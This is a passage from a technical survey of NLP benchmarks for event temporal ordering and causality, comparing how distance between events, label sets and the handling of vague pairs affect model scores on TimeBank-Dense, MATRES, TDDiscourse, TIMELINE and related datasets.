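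Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine differ sharply in where their causal pairs lie. *DAPrompt* (Xiang, Zhan and Wang, 2023) reports 318 causal pairs in Causal-TimeBank, 300 within one sentence and 18 across sentences. For EventStoryLine it reports 1,770 within sentences and 3,855 across, so about 69 percent of the pairs cross a sentence boundary. (The paper gives a total of 5,655, but the two counts add up to 5,625.) *Advancing Event Causality Identification via Heuristic Semantic Dependency Inquiry Network* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same figures for pairs within sentences, 298 and 1,770.

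Li and colleagues also report that 3.1 percent of event pairs within sentences in Causal-TimeBank have a causal link, compared with 22.7 percent in EventStoryLine. A program that labels every pair non-causal would therefore be right on about 97 percent of these pairs in Causal-TimeBank, which is one reason researchers report F1 for the causal pairs instead of accuracy.

Causal-TimeBank has a narrow range partly because it focuses on explicit causes, and a writer who uses a phrase like "resulted in" usually names both events in the same sentence. In the news item about Halmouth, the wage cut probably led to the strike, but the two events are two sentences apart and no causal word connects them, so a benchmark of explicit causes within sentences would not include that pair.

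Causal-TimeBank has only 18 cross-sentence pairs, which also limits what researchers can measure. Xiang and colleagues test their system on pairs within and across sentences in EventStoryLine, but only within sentences in Causal-TimeBank, because 18 pairs are too few for a separate test. One more correct answer would raise recall by more than five points.

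## The same models on nearby and distant event pairs

A benchmark limited to nearby event pairs inflates scores only if models do worse on distant pairs. Models may do worse on distant pairs because the text rarely connects the events directly, or better because the events are often also far apart in time. In the Halmouth news item, the names of the months are enough to order all four distant pairs. The only two events without a clear order, the collapse and the explosion, are mentioned in the same sentence.

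Researchers who tested the same models on nearby and distant pairs have reached different answers about which are harder.

### Two sets of distant pairs

*TDDiscourse* (Naik, Breitfeller and Rose, 2019) added two sets of distant event pairs to the 36 articles of TimeBank-Dense. Both sets use five labels: before, after, simultaneous, includes and is included.

The automatic subset uses dates that an earlier project had assigned to many of the events. A program compared the dates and derived a label where it could. For example, it labeled an event on March 3 as coming before one that happened sometime after March 5. If both happened sometime after March 5, the program skipped the pair. Three volunteers checked 100 of the labels and unanimously accepted 99.

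The manual subset is a random sample of the distant pairs that the program could not label. Naik and colleagues labeled these themselves, in up to three steps:

1. They looked for clues anywhere in the article, such as dates or two mentions of the same event.
2. If the clues were not enough, they used general knowledge of causes and prerequisites. People cook dinner before they eat it, for instance.
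3. If that didn't help either, they assumed that the event mentioned first also came first.

In steps 2 and 3, they chose "includes" instead of "before" if the earlier event was long, such as a war that forces people to evacuate.

They then adapted four existing systems. CAEVO applies a series of rules and small classifiers, starting with the most precise. The BiLSTM is a neural network that reads the grammatical path from each event to the top of its sentence. The perceptron is a simpler classifier that labels each pair separately. The fourth system adds constraints to the perceptron that discourage contradictory answers. The table gives F1 scores, which for TimeBank-Dense cover only pairs with a definite label.

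| System | TimeBank-Dense (local) | Automatic subset (distant) | Manual subset (distant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 40.5 | 33.2 | 37.1 |
| CAEVO | 48.2 | 42.5 | 16.1 |
| BiLSTM | 48.4 | 51.8 | 24.3 |
| Perceptron | 37.7 | 43.2 | 22.7 |
| Perceptron with constraints | 58.4 | 46.1 | 23.8 |

The system that scored highest on local pairs dropped from 58.4 there to 23.8 on the manual subset, where no system matched the majority baseline. On the automatic subset, every system beat the baseline, and the BiLSTM and the plain perceptron scored higher than they had on local pairs.

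About 80 percent of the pairs in both the manual and automatic subsets are less than ten sentences apart, so distance cannot explain why the manual subset is so much harder. Naik and colleagues examined 217 pairs from three test articles and noted what a reader needs to know to label them. The sentences that contain the two events are enough for 91 percent of the automatic pairs but only 25 percent of the manual pairs. Labeling requires reasoning about other events in the article for 59 percent of the manual pairs and 9 percent of the automatic pairs. It requires recognizing a cause or prerequisite for 64 percent of the manual pairs and 29 percent of the automatic pairs.

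### Why the manual subset is unusually hard

The manual subset contains only distant pairs that the program could not label from dates. Neither subset represents distant pairs as a whole, but the published counts allow a rough estimate of the mix. Rogers and colleagues found 79,001 event pairs in the 36 articles. TimeBank-Dense covers about 6,100 of these and the automatic subset about 38,300, which leaves about 34,600 pairs like those in the manual subset. About 53 percent of distant pairs would then resemble the automatic subset and 47 percent the manual one.

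Averaging the scores in that proportion gives the perceptron with constraints about 36 on all distant pairs, compared with 58 on local pairs. The plain perceptron gets about 33, compared with 38. These averages are approximate because F1 scores do not average exactly and the counts come from different projects. They suggest that distant pairs as a whole were harder for these systems, but by much less than the manual subset implies, and that the size of the drop depends on the system. The perceptron with constraints dropped more because the constraints added 21 points on the local pairs in TimeBank-Dense but only 3 on the automatic subset and 1 on the manual subset.

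The treatment of unclear pairs widens the gap further. The local scores exclude every pair that the TimeBank-Dense annotators labeled "vague". The manual subset, which tests distant pairs, has no such label because Naik and colleagues wanted to keep annotators from overusing it, so its unclear pairs stay in the test with a definite label.

For some of these pairs, that label is only a guess based on the order in which the article mentions the events. A model cannot find the expected answer by understanding the article better, but it could learn the annotators' rule, which would be a dataset shortcut. Naik and colleagues do not report how many pairs reached the third step.

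The datasets also differ in how often they use the labels "includes" and "is included", which make up 57 percent of the manual test set, 24 percent of the automatic one and about a fifth of the definite labels in TimeBank-Dense. To choose between "before" and "includes", a model has to determine when the earlier event ended, which people also find hard. In 64 percent of the disagreements over the manual test set, one annotator chose "before" or "after" and the other chose one of the inclusion labels.

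Naik and colleagues also examined 100 manual pairs that every system got wrong. Forty required general knowledge, such as that "military actions" and "air strikes" could refer to the same event. Thirty-one were difficult because they included an event that was hypothetical or had not happened, which the annotators had treated as real. TimeBank-Dense also contains such events, but its annotators could answer "vague".

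Lost coverage is an additional cause of CAEVO's very low score and accounts for much of its drop. Its precision on the manual subset was 32.3 and its recall 10.7, so it gave an answer for only about a third of the pairs.

### Near and distant pairs within TIMELINE

A comparison within one benchmark avoids some of these problems, because the same people labeled the near and distant pairs by the same method. Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro tested two neural models on MATRES and on their own benchmark, TIMELINE. The second model has constraints against contradictory answers. They also split TIMELINE's test pairs by distance and by type of event:

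| Test pairs | Basic model | Model with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| MATRES | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| TIMELINE, all pairs | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| TIMELINE, up to four sentences apart | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| TIMELINE, more than four sentences apart | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| TIMELINE, two verbs | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| TIMELINE, at least one event that is not a verb | 60.5 | 61.4 |

The better model scored nearly 13 points lower on TIMELINE than on MATRES. The distant pairs, which MATRES lacks, don't explain the drop, because within TIMELINE they were slightly easier than the nearby ones. Nouns and other non-verbs, which MATRES also lacks, account for only about two points of it, since the model still scored just 71.1 on pairs of verbs. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as the articles or how the annotators labeled them.

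The 2.8-point advantage of distant pairs within TIMELINE is small enough to be due to chance. The test set has 685 pairs, so the standard error of a difference between two halves would be about 3.5 points. The result doesn't establish that distant pairs are easier, though it gives no sign that they are harder. The gap of nearly ten points between verbs and other events is better supported.

Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro attribute the advantage partly to event type, because 26.1 percent of the near pairs involve a non-verb, compared with 21.5 percent of the distant ones. But multiplying that difference of 4.6 percentage points by the ten-point gap in scores between pairs with and without a non-verb changes the result by less than half a point.

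The labels may also have contributed. TIMELINE's annotators gave each event a date, and a program compared the dates in every pair of events. Annotators answered questions about the order of events from the same day only when the events were in the same sentence. In most other cases, the program labeled same-day pairs "vague", and the researchers removed all vague pairs before training and testing.

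If an article reports that a minister announced a lockdown and, eight sentences later, that shops closed that evening, the test would exclude this pair. If both events were in one sentence, an annotator could mark the announcement as earlier, and the test would include the pair. As a result, nearly all distant pairs in the test have events on different days, while some near pairs have events only hours apart. Models can often order events from different days using the tense and dates in each event's own sentence. This would also fit the results on the automatic subset of TDDiscourse, whose labels come from dates too. However, the effect is limited to pairs in the same sentence, so it could explain only a small advantage.

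### The hardest pairs in NarrativeTime

Rogers and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction on NarrativeTime, where they kept vague pairs in the test. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.31 and an accuracy of 47 percent on all pairs, 0.29 and 41 percent on pairs more than 100 words apart, and only 0.19 and 27 percent on pairs within ten words of each other. Pairs at intermediate distances must have been the easiest, because accuracy on all pairs was higher than on either of these groups.

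The model often confused "simultaneous" with "before" and "after", which Rogers and colleagues consider a likely reason for the low score on close pairs. Writers tend to put events that happened in quick succession next to each other, as in "John called, texted and left voicemails". Annotators also disagreed most often about whether such events happened in sequence or at roughly the same time, so some of the model's mistakes on close pairs may reflect differences between readers. Separating those differences from the model's own errors would require knowing how often annotators agreed at each distance, but the published human score, a macro-F1 of 0.57, covers all pairs together.

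Benchmarks differ in how they treat such pairs. Annotators of TimeBank-Dense could label them "vague", and some scores exclude pairs with that label. Benchmarks with complete timelines keep them in the test, so local pairs can look easy on one benchmark and hard on another even when both use the same articles.

### Newer models on the manual subset

Newer systems do much better on the manual subset of TDDiscourse. In *Consistent Discourse-level Temporal Relation Extraction Using Large Language Models*, Fan and Strube (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on it, changing the usual procedure in three ways. The models received only the passages around the two events, and they compared the events' start and end points before choosing a label. In a second round of training, called self-reflection, they were given their own contradictory answers to reconsider.

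The larger model (70 billion parameters) reached an F1 of 57.9, about 20 points above the majority baseline, and the smaller one (8 billion) reached 55.3. Self-reflection made the smaller model's answers more consistent but not more correct. The share of event triples without a contradiction rose from 82.6 to 91.3 percent, while F1 fell slightly, from 55.8 to 55.3.

Fan and Strube also report accuracy by the number of sentences between the events. The last row of the table below combines their three most distant groups, which are small.

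| Sentences between the events | Test pairs | Fine-tuned, selected passages | Fine-tuned, whole article | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 245 | 57.0% | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| 3–5 | 472 | 53.4% | 45.1% | 15.5% |
| 6–8 | 381 | 61.9% | 51.7% | 17.4% |
| 9–11 | 231 | 62.3% | 49.4% | 16.5% |
| 12–14 | 101 | 66.3% | 51.5% | 15.8% |
| 15 or more | 70 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 18.6% |

When the model read selected passages, its accuracy was about 55 percent for events up to five sentences apart and 62 percent for events further apart. The difference is about three times its standard error if the pairs are treated as independent. The difference also appeared when the model read the whole article, so the choice of passages did not cause it.

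Fan and Strube conclude that language models trained on collections of distant pairs have trouble learning short-range relations. The mix of labels could be another reason for the difference between nearby and distant pairs, since the models did better on common labels than on rare ones, and the mix may change with distance. The model without fine-tuning shows no trend with distance, but this is weak evidence about difficulty because the model was right on only about 17 percent of pairs at any distance, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five labels.

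### Reasoning models on local and distant sets

Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, tested language models on 52 datasets about the structure of texts, including TimeBank-Dense and the manual subset of TDDiscourse. Several were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. None had special training for the task. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | TimeBank-Dense (local) | Manual subset (distant) |
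|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (not a reasoning model) | 27.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 38.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 43.4 | 36.7 |

Every model in the main comparison scored lower on the distant pairs, by 2 to 11 points. But the prompt put the distant pairs at a disadvantage. It offered "none" as a sixth answer and told models to choose it if they were unsure. That answer is often correct on TimeBank-Dense, where it stands for "vague", but it is always wrong on the distant pairs in the manual subset, so a model that chose it when unsure, as instructed, lost points.

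Even the best scores are close to what a program could get without reading the articles. Between 40 and 47 percent of the event pairs in TimeBank-Dense are vague, depending on which of Naik and colleagues' figures one uses, so always answering "none" would score about as well as GPT-5-mini. Always answering "includes" would score about 38 on the manual subset. When a model barely matches the baseline on two tests, the difference between its scores is weak evidence about which test is harder.

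It is also unclear how much of each article GPT-5-mini saw when it scored 36.7. Li and Carenini tested the models both with the whole article and with only the sentences containing the two events, and GPT-5-mini's other score on the manual subset was 27.9. According to the paper's text, the higher score came from the whole article, but according to the captions of the detailed results, it came from the isolated sentences. If the captions are right, the gap between local and distant pairs with whole articles is 15.5 points instead of 6.7.

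Date arithmetic does not seem to be the obstacle, since GPT-5-mini correctly answered 88 percent of a separate set of questions such as when a war ended if it began in 360 BC and lasted eight years. On the news articles, it could usually tell "before" from "after" but handled overlapping events poorly. It chose the inclusion labels too rarely on TimeBank-Dense and too often on the manual subset.

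Systems trained for the task also show a gap. Li and Carenini list one small system, DTRE, at 70.2 on TimeBank-Dense and 56.3 on the manual subset. The selection of the manual pairs could explain that difference, but the prompt cannot. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the strongest current models can do.

### Causes within and across sentences

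Models that look for causal relations consistently score higher when both events are in the same sentence. Liu, Xiang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification*, built a system that starts with the causal links it predicts most confidently and uses them to find others. When the system had to find causal pairs in the EventStoryLine benchmark and identify which event was the cause, its F1 was 60.0 for events in the same sentence and 42.8 for events in different sentences.

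This does not necessarily mean that causes are harder to recognize across sentences, because causal pairs are also rarer there. When most pairs are not causal, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong answers, which lowers precision. Let *s* be the share of pairs that are causal, *r* the model's recall and *f* the share of non-causal pairs that it wrongly calls causal. Then

precision = *sr* / [*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

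Li, Gao and colleagues put *s*, the share of event pairs that are causal, at 22.7 percent within sentences. The share across sentences can be estimated from the size of the corpus. If the corpus's 5,334 event mentions were spread evenly over its 258 documents, there would be about 52,500 pairs, of which about 7,800 are within sentences. The 3,855 causal pairs across sentences would then be 8.6 percent of the remaining 44,700. An uneven spread would produce more pairs, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

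Liu and colleagues also report how well five earlier systems detected causal relations, regardless of direction. The third column below shows the F1 each system would have across sentences if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same as within sentences and only the share of causal pairs changed.

| System | F1 within sentences | Expected F1 across sentences | Actual F1 across sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
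| BERT | 52.0 | 38 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | 52.7 | 40 | 35.3 |
| Longformer | 56.5 | 34 | 35.5 |
| ERGO | 59.0 | 36 | 45.8 |
| SENDIR | 66.2 | 49 | 48.3 |

The lower share of causal pairs is enough to explain nearly all of SENDIR's drop, and would account for a larger drop than Longformer and ERGO had. BERT and RoBERTa, the two simplest systems, did about four points worse than expected from that share alone, so distance may have made the task somewhat harder for them.

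A benchmark limited to single sentences would still overstate F1 on whole documents. Someone who uses SENDIR to find all the causal links in an article will get many false alarms, whatever the reason. But the inflation would come mostly from the share of pairs that are causal, so a model that reads long texts better would not necessarily remove it.

### What else changes with distance

The choice of benchmark can affect a score far more than distance does. MAVEN-ERE consists mostly of distant pairs, yet Fan and Strube's larger model scored 91.9 on it, 34 points more than on the manual subset of TDDiscourse. But always answering "before" scores 84.8 on MAVEN-ERE. Compared with always choosing the most common label, the model eliminated about 47 percent of the errors on MAVEN-ERE and 32 percent on the manual subset, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw scores.

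For event order, the large drops on distant pairs come from comparisons between benchmarks, in which different people chose and labeled the pairs. Within TIMELINE, NarrativeTime and the manual subset, distant pairs were about as easy as near ones or easier. If distance were the main difficulty, scores should have dropped there too. Much of the drop is more likely due to the manual subset, which leaves out pairs whose order can be worked out from dates, forces a label on unclear pairs and has many inclusion labels.

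The comparisons within benchmarks also have confounds, since near and distant pairs can still differ in their labels, event types and how often readers agree about them. NarrativeTime would allow a better-controlled test, because two annotators labeled every pair in the same articles. Researchers could select near and distant pairs of verbs on which both annotators agreed, match them by label, and compare a model's accuracy on the two groups.

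## The effect of fewer relation types and of dropping unclear pairs

Merging relation types and rescoring the same answers cannot lower a model's accuracy, but how much a score rises depends on the model's mistakes and on how the score averages the labels. Sakhawat and colleagues measured the effect on macro-F1. They had five models label every pair of events in their narratives using Allen's thirteen relations, then merged the labels into four: before, after, equal, and a single label for the ten relations in which the events overlap or touch.

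| Model | 13 labels | 4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.496 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.267 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.189 |

The four-label figure in the last row follows from the formula for a majority baseline. The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, returned almost no usable answers. All the scores are low partly because the models left many pairs unanswered, and unanswered pairs count as errors.

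DeepSeek's score rose by 0.23 although none of its answers changed, mostly because the merger reduced the number of labels being averaged from 13 to 4. The merger didn't affect "before" and "after", for which the model's F1 was 0.65 and 0.56. Together these two labels add 1.21/13, or 0.09, to the first average and 1.21/4, or 0.30, to the second, which accounts for 0.21 of the 0.23. The contribution of all the other labels rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. So the merger raised the score mainly by giving less weight to relations the model handled badly, such as "overlaps", for which no model had an F1 above 0.07.

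Merging relation types by starting point, as in MATRES, would count different mistakes as correct. DeepSeek answered "before" for 33 percent of the "meets" pairs and 24 percent of the "overlaps" pairs. These answers are still wrong under the four labels in the table, but they would be right if only the starting points counted.

### The same systems on six labels and four

TimeBank-Dense has six labels and MATRES has four, and many researchers test their systems on both. *Will LLMs Replace the Encoder-Only Models in Temporal Relation Classification?* (Roccabruna, Rizzoli and Riccardi, 2024) compares RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, with seven larger models. *Only One Relation Possible?* (Hu, Huang and Feng, 2024) includes a similarly trained RoBERTa system as a baseline. The table also includes three systems from the comparison in *WISTERIA*. All scores are micro-F1.

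| System | Reported by | TimeBank-Dense | MATRES | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | Roccabruna and colleagues | 83.1 | 87.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | Roccabruna and colleagues | 55.4 | 84.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | Roccabruna and colleagues | 31.4 | 65.3 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained | Hu and colleagues | 65.4 | 82.0 | 16.6 |
| BERT, trained | *WISTERIA* | 62.2 | 77.2 | 15.0 |
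| Unified Framework | *WISTERIA* | 68.1 | 82.6 | 14.5 |
| WISTERIA | *WISTERIA* | 83.1 | 84.3 | 1.2 |

Every system in the table did better with four labels, but the gap ranges from 1 to 34 points. The number of labels is the same in every row, so something else must also affect the gap.

Scores for individual labels show how the extra labels lower the overall score. The RoBERTa system of Roccabruna and colleagues had about the same F1 for "before" and "after" on TimeBank-Dense (88.6 and 86.7) as on MATRES (91.8 and 86.2). It reached only 56.6 for "includes" and 59.2 for "is included", which MATRES doesn't have. Its F1 for "equal" was zero on both. If every label counts equally, the average is 58.2 on TimeBank-Dense and 59.3 on MATRES, so the gap between the benchmarks almost disappears.

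The larger models had more trouble. The trained Llama 2 13B never identified an inclusion correctly, and its F1 for "before" fell from 88.6 on MATRES to 65.8. The test format may have contributed, because in two of the three prompts the model answered a yes-or-no question for each label, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as errors. Each extra label adds a question and so another chance of contradiction. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not show a similar drop.

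For the RoBERTa systems, the share of unclear pairs matters more than the extra labels. Roccabruna and colleagues removed all vague pairs before training and testing. According to Hu and colleagues, such pairs make up 47.7 percent of TimeBank-Dense and 12.1 percent of MATRES. If the test sets included vague pairs in those proportions, a model trained without the "vague" label would give each of them a definite order. Under the F1 commonly used for MATRES, RoBERTa's scores would then fall from 83.1 to about 57 on TimeBank-Dense and from 87.6 to about 82 on MATRES. The gap would grow from 4.5 to about 25 points with the same model and the same definite labels. The gap for Hu and colleagues' baseline, which can predict "vague", is between those two values.

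MATRES also includes only verbs, compares only events on the same time axis, and has higher agreement between annotators. It has more training pairs (10,404 compared with 4,032, according to *WISTERIA*). Any of these differences could raise scores even if the number of labels stayed the same.

Eirew and colleagues tested the same systems on a version of NarrativeTime that uses the same articles and six labels as TimeBank-Dense. A trained system scored 55.2 on TimeBank-Dense and 64.9 on NarrativeTime, and GPT-4o with their best method scored 42.8 and 58.4. New annotation and a different selection of pairs raised scores by about 10 and 16 points, even though the labels were the same. The same two systems scored 25 and 20 points higher on MATRES than on TimeBank-Dense.

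For prompted models, the gap between TimeBank-Dense and MATRES scores can reverse. *ConTempo* (Niu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 67.6 on TimeBank-Dense and 41.6 on MATRES.

### Building an interval relation from four comparisons

Benchmark makers usually keep the list of labels short because even experts disagree over a long one, as Eirew and colleagues note. Recent annotation still uses a short list. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), annotators say which event started first, or choose "simultaneous" or "too hard to tell".

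Sousa and colleagues built a system, Interval from Point, that produces detailed relations without choosing among them directly. It works in three steps:

1. A small language model compares the start and end of event A with the start and end of event B, which makes four comparisons. For each, it gives the probabilities of "before", "equal" and "after".
2. The system repeats each comparison with the two points swapped and multiplies the matching probabilities. For example, it multiplies the probability that A's start came before B's by the probability that B's start came after A's.
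3. For each interval relation, it multiplies the four probabilities that the relation requires. It then chooses the relation with the highest product.

In the Halmouth item, the strike contains the collapse of the crane. Suppose the second step gives these values: 0.9 that the strike started before the collapse started, 0.95 that it started before the collapse ended, 0.8 that it ended after the collapse started, and 0.7 that it ended after the collapse ended. The product for "contains" is 0.48. "Overlaps" requires the same first three comparisons but has the strike ending before the collapse ended. If the value for that last comparison is 0.2, the product is 0.14, so the system chooses "contains". Four comparisons with three possible answers each give 81 combinations, but only 13 describe a possible arrangement of two intervals, and the last step excludes the other 68.

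This method also produces more training examples. Each labeled pair yields four comparisons, and reversing them doubles the number, so 9,217 pairs became 73,736 comparisons. But it needs detailed labels. If a dataset uses "before" for events that meet, the conversion wrongly places the end of one before the start of the other. Sousa and colleagues therefore used the TempEval-3 data.

The system reached a temporal awareness score of 70.1 percent, the best result on TempEval-3, with a model of only 360 million parameters. A model of the same size that chose interval labels directly did worse. Most of the difference came from the system's higher F1 scores for "simultaneous" and "includes".

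Yet the system gave only five answers: before, after, simultaneous, includes and is included. It never chose "meets", "starts", "finishes" or their inverses, so its F1 for those six relations is zero. (TimeML has no label for "overlaps".) Each of the six requires two end points to coincide, and the model rarely gave equality a high probability. Its F1 for equal starting points was 52.0. The original training pairs contain only 89 cases where one event starts exactly when the other ends, and the test set contains 17.

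A score of 70.1 percent shows that a small model can learn to recognize inclusion, which MATRES merges into other labels, but not that it can handle the full set of relations. For the rarest relations, the result reflects the lack of examples more than what models can learn. With prompting alone, the two strongest models in the narrative study reached an F1 of 0.16 to 0.22 for "starts" and "meets".

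The labels for rare relations may be unreliable. Sakhawat and colleagues have not yet measured agreement between annotators on their full corpus, and they regard "meets" as their least reliable label. On 182 pairs labeled "meets", at least four models answered "before". When the researchers merged "meets" into "before" and its inverse into "after", DeepSeek's macro-F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.283, so unreliable "meets" labels do not explain its low score.

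### What researchers do with vague pairs

Researchers treat vague pairs in several ways, and the differences affect scores at least as much as the choice of labels.

| Work | Benchmark | Treatment of vague pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro | TIMELINE | removed before training and testing |
| Roccabruna and colleagues | TimeBank-Dense, MATRES, TIMELINE | removed before training and testing |
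| Niu and colleagues | corrected MATRES test | removed from the test |
| Niu and colleagues | TimeBank-Dense, MATRES | kept in the test, no credit for "vague" |
| Eirew and colleagues | TimeBank-Dense, MATRES, NarrativeTime | kept in the test, no credit for "vague" |
| Hu and colleagues | TimeBank-Dense, MATRES | kept in the test, no credit for "vague" |

Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro removed the most unclear pairs, 61 percent of all the pairs they had labeled. They say they did so because the label for unclear pairs is an overrepresented catch-all for anything ambiguous, and because earlier papers had not scored it either.

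Scores for the same system can be hard to compare across papers. *Distilling Multi-Scale Knowledge for Event Temporal Relation Extraction* (Yao, Breitfeller and colleagues, 2024) introduced MulCo, which combines a language model with a graph of the whole document. *GDLLM* (Zhao, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists MulCo at 85.6 on TimeBank-Dense and 90.4 on MATRES. When Niu and colleagues rebuilt MulCo and kept the vague pairs in the test, it scored 67.5 and 82.1. The score was 18 points lower on TimeBank-Dense, which has many vague pairs, and 8 points lower on MATRES, which has few. This pattern would be expected if the higher scores came from tests without vague pairs, but a flaw in the rebuilt system could also explain the difference.

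Zhao and colleagues write that they exclude "vague" from their scores, but their MATRES test must still have included the vague pairs. Their system's recall on that test (95.9) is higher than its precision (86.5), so it gave definite labels to more pairs than the annotators did.

### Pairs that allow more than one relation

Hu and colleagues argue that "vague" means more than one relation is possible, and that it is not a separate kind of relation. In their example, a parent writes that their son has fallen asleep, which gives the parent some free time to read. If the son wakes up while the parent is reading, his sleep overlaps the reading but starts and ends earlier, which is all that their definition of "before" requires. If he sleeps until the parent has finished, his sleep includes the reading. The pair would not be vague in MATRES, because the son fell asleep first either way.

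Their system estimates the likelihood of each definite relation separately and compares each estimate with a learned threshold. If exactly one relation passes, the system outputs that relation. If none or several pass, it outputs "vague". The training data don't show which relations are possible for a vague pair, so the system treats three as possible: the two it rates most likely, and the one that puts the events' starts in the same order as the top-rated relation but their ends in a different order.

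The researchers tested these guesses against a dataset that keeps the separate answers of three annotators. For vague pairs that the system recognized, its best guess matched one of the annotators' answers 82 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for an ordinary classifier and 60 percent for random guessing. Its two best guesses both matched in 63 percent of cases, compared with 49 and 30 percent. Deleting vague pairs thus discards information about which orders remain possible.

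The gain on TimeBank-Dense is less clear. With a smaller language model, F1 rose from 65.3 to 67.9. Recall rose from 59 to 70 percent on definite pairs but fell from 77 to 64 percent on vague ones. If about 45 percent of the test pairs are vague, accuracy over all six labels was about 67 percent for both systems. The new system had a higher F1 because it predicted "vague" less often, which raises F1 as it is usually computed.

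### The label errors that led to CleanMATRES

Some pairs that benchmarks label vague have a clear order. *ConTempo* reports that two of its authors separately relabeled all 837 pairs in the MATRES test set and then settled their disagreements. They call the result CleanMATRES.

| Original label | Pairs | Label upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 424 | 405 | 96% |
| after | 269 | 256 | 95% |
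| equal | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| vague | 113 | 24 | 21% |

One article reports the death of the last surviving member of the team that first conquered Everest in 1953, but MATRES labels the order of the conquest and the death "vague". It gives the same label to the order of a man's winning a marathon and his "finishing in 3:07:35", although the two happened at the same moment. Niu and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the two questions about starting points, which don't explain how to treat two mentions of one event.

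They changed 142 labels, 89 of which had been "vague". They then dropped the pairs that still looked vague, because they considered the judgment too subjective. A version of their system scored 82.0 on the original test and 91.4 on CleanMATRES. This rise reflects both the corrections and the removal of vague pairs. As a rough guide, the two RoBERTa systems in the earlier table scored 82.0 on MATRES with vague pairs and 87.6 without them, so the removal may account for more than half of the rise.

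GPT-4's score rose much more, from 41.6 to 76.5. Its original answers would have scored at most about 60 on the new test, even if every correction and deletion had favored it, so GPT-4 must have answered differently the second time, probably because "vague" was no longer a choice. Removing a label can therefore change a model's answers as well as how researchers score them.

The corrections also raise doubts about very high scores on the original test. The two people who relabeled the test kept 93 percent of its definite labels, while Zhao and colleagues' system matched 95.9 percent of them. The system may have learned some of the original annotators' habits from the training data, though the two people could also have made mistakes.

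### Whether unclear pairs belong in a test

The case for leaving out vague pairs is that the text doesn't settle which event came first, so there is no right answer to test. Roccabruna and colleagues argue that "vague" is a way to handle ambiguity and disagreement between annotators, not a temporal relation. The errors in MATRES strengthen this case, because a model lost points for correctly placing the conquest of Everest before the climber's death.

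Recognizing when a text doesn't settle the order of two events is part of the skill of ordering events. Someone who uses a system to build a timeline from a new article doesn't know in advance which pairs are unclear. Eirew and colleagues excluded two datasets from their experiments because the datasets lack the label "vague". Their method labels every pair in a document, and without "vague" it would have to assign an order to pairs whose order the text doesn't settle.

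The better of TIMELINE's two original models had an F1 of 69 on pairs with a definite label. Its training data contained no vague pairs, so it would give every pair in an article a definite order. If 61 percent of the pairs in the test articles are vague, only 27 percent of its answers would match the annotators' labels, and its F1 on all pairs would fall to about 39.

Unreliable labels are not a good reason to drop the unclear pairs in TIMELINE. The published counts give an F1 between two annotators of 96 percent for "vague" and about 91 percent for "before" and "after". Part of the agreement on "vague" comes from a program that automatically gave most same-day pairs that label, but the annotators did not disagree about the unclear pairs more than about others.

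Errors in the labels are a reason to correct them, and the effect of dropping the pairs that are still vague depends on how many there are. After the corrections to MATRES, only 37 of the 837 test pairs were still vague, so dropping them changes the task very little. In TimeBank-Dense and TIMELINE, dropping vague pairs removes about half of all pairs or more, and the score then covers only pairs that a person has already judged to have a clear order.

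## Baselines that ignore part of the input

Another way to find out what a benchmark requires is to hide part of each test item from the model. Researchers call a model tested this way a partial-input baseline. Ordering the events in a news story should require reading the story, so a model that receives only the two event words should do little better than guessing. If it does much better, the benchmark contains a dataset shortcut or tests something other than reading. The text-order baseline is a simple version that needs no training and uses only the positions of the two events in the text.

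### How the test works

The steps below expand slightly on the procedure that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe:

1. Decide which information the task should require, such as the passage around two events.
2. Remove that information from every training item and every test item.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.
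5. Compare its score with the majority baseline and with a model that had the full input.

The third step is necessary because a model trained on complete items may fail on reduced ones simply for being unfamiliar with their form, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*.

One way to summarize the comparison is to ask how much of the full model's gain over the majority baseline survives without the hidden information:

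(partial − majority) / (full − majority)

If the majority baseline scores 50 percent, the partial-input model 70 and the full model 90, half of the gain survives.

### Textual inference without the first sentence

Two papers from 2018 applied this test to natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to determine whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer.

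For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It labeled 67.0 percent of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the corresponding figures were 53.9 and 35.4 percent.

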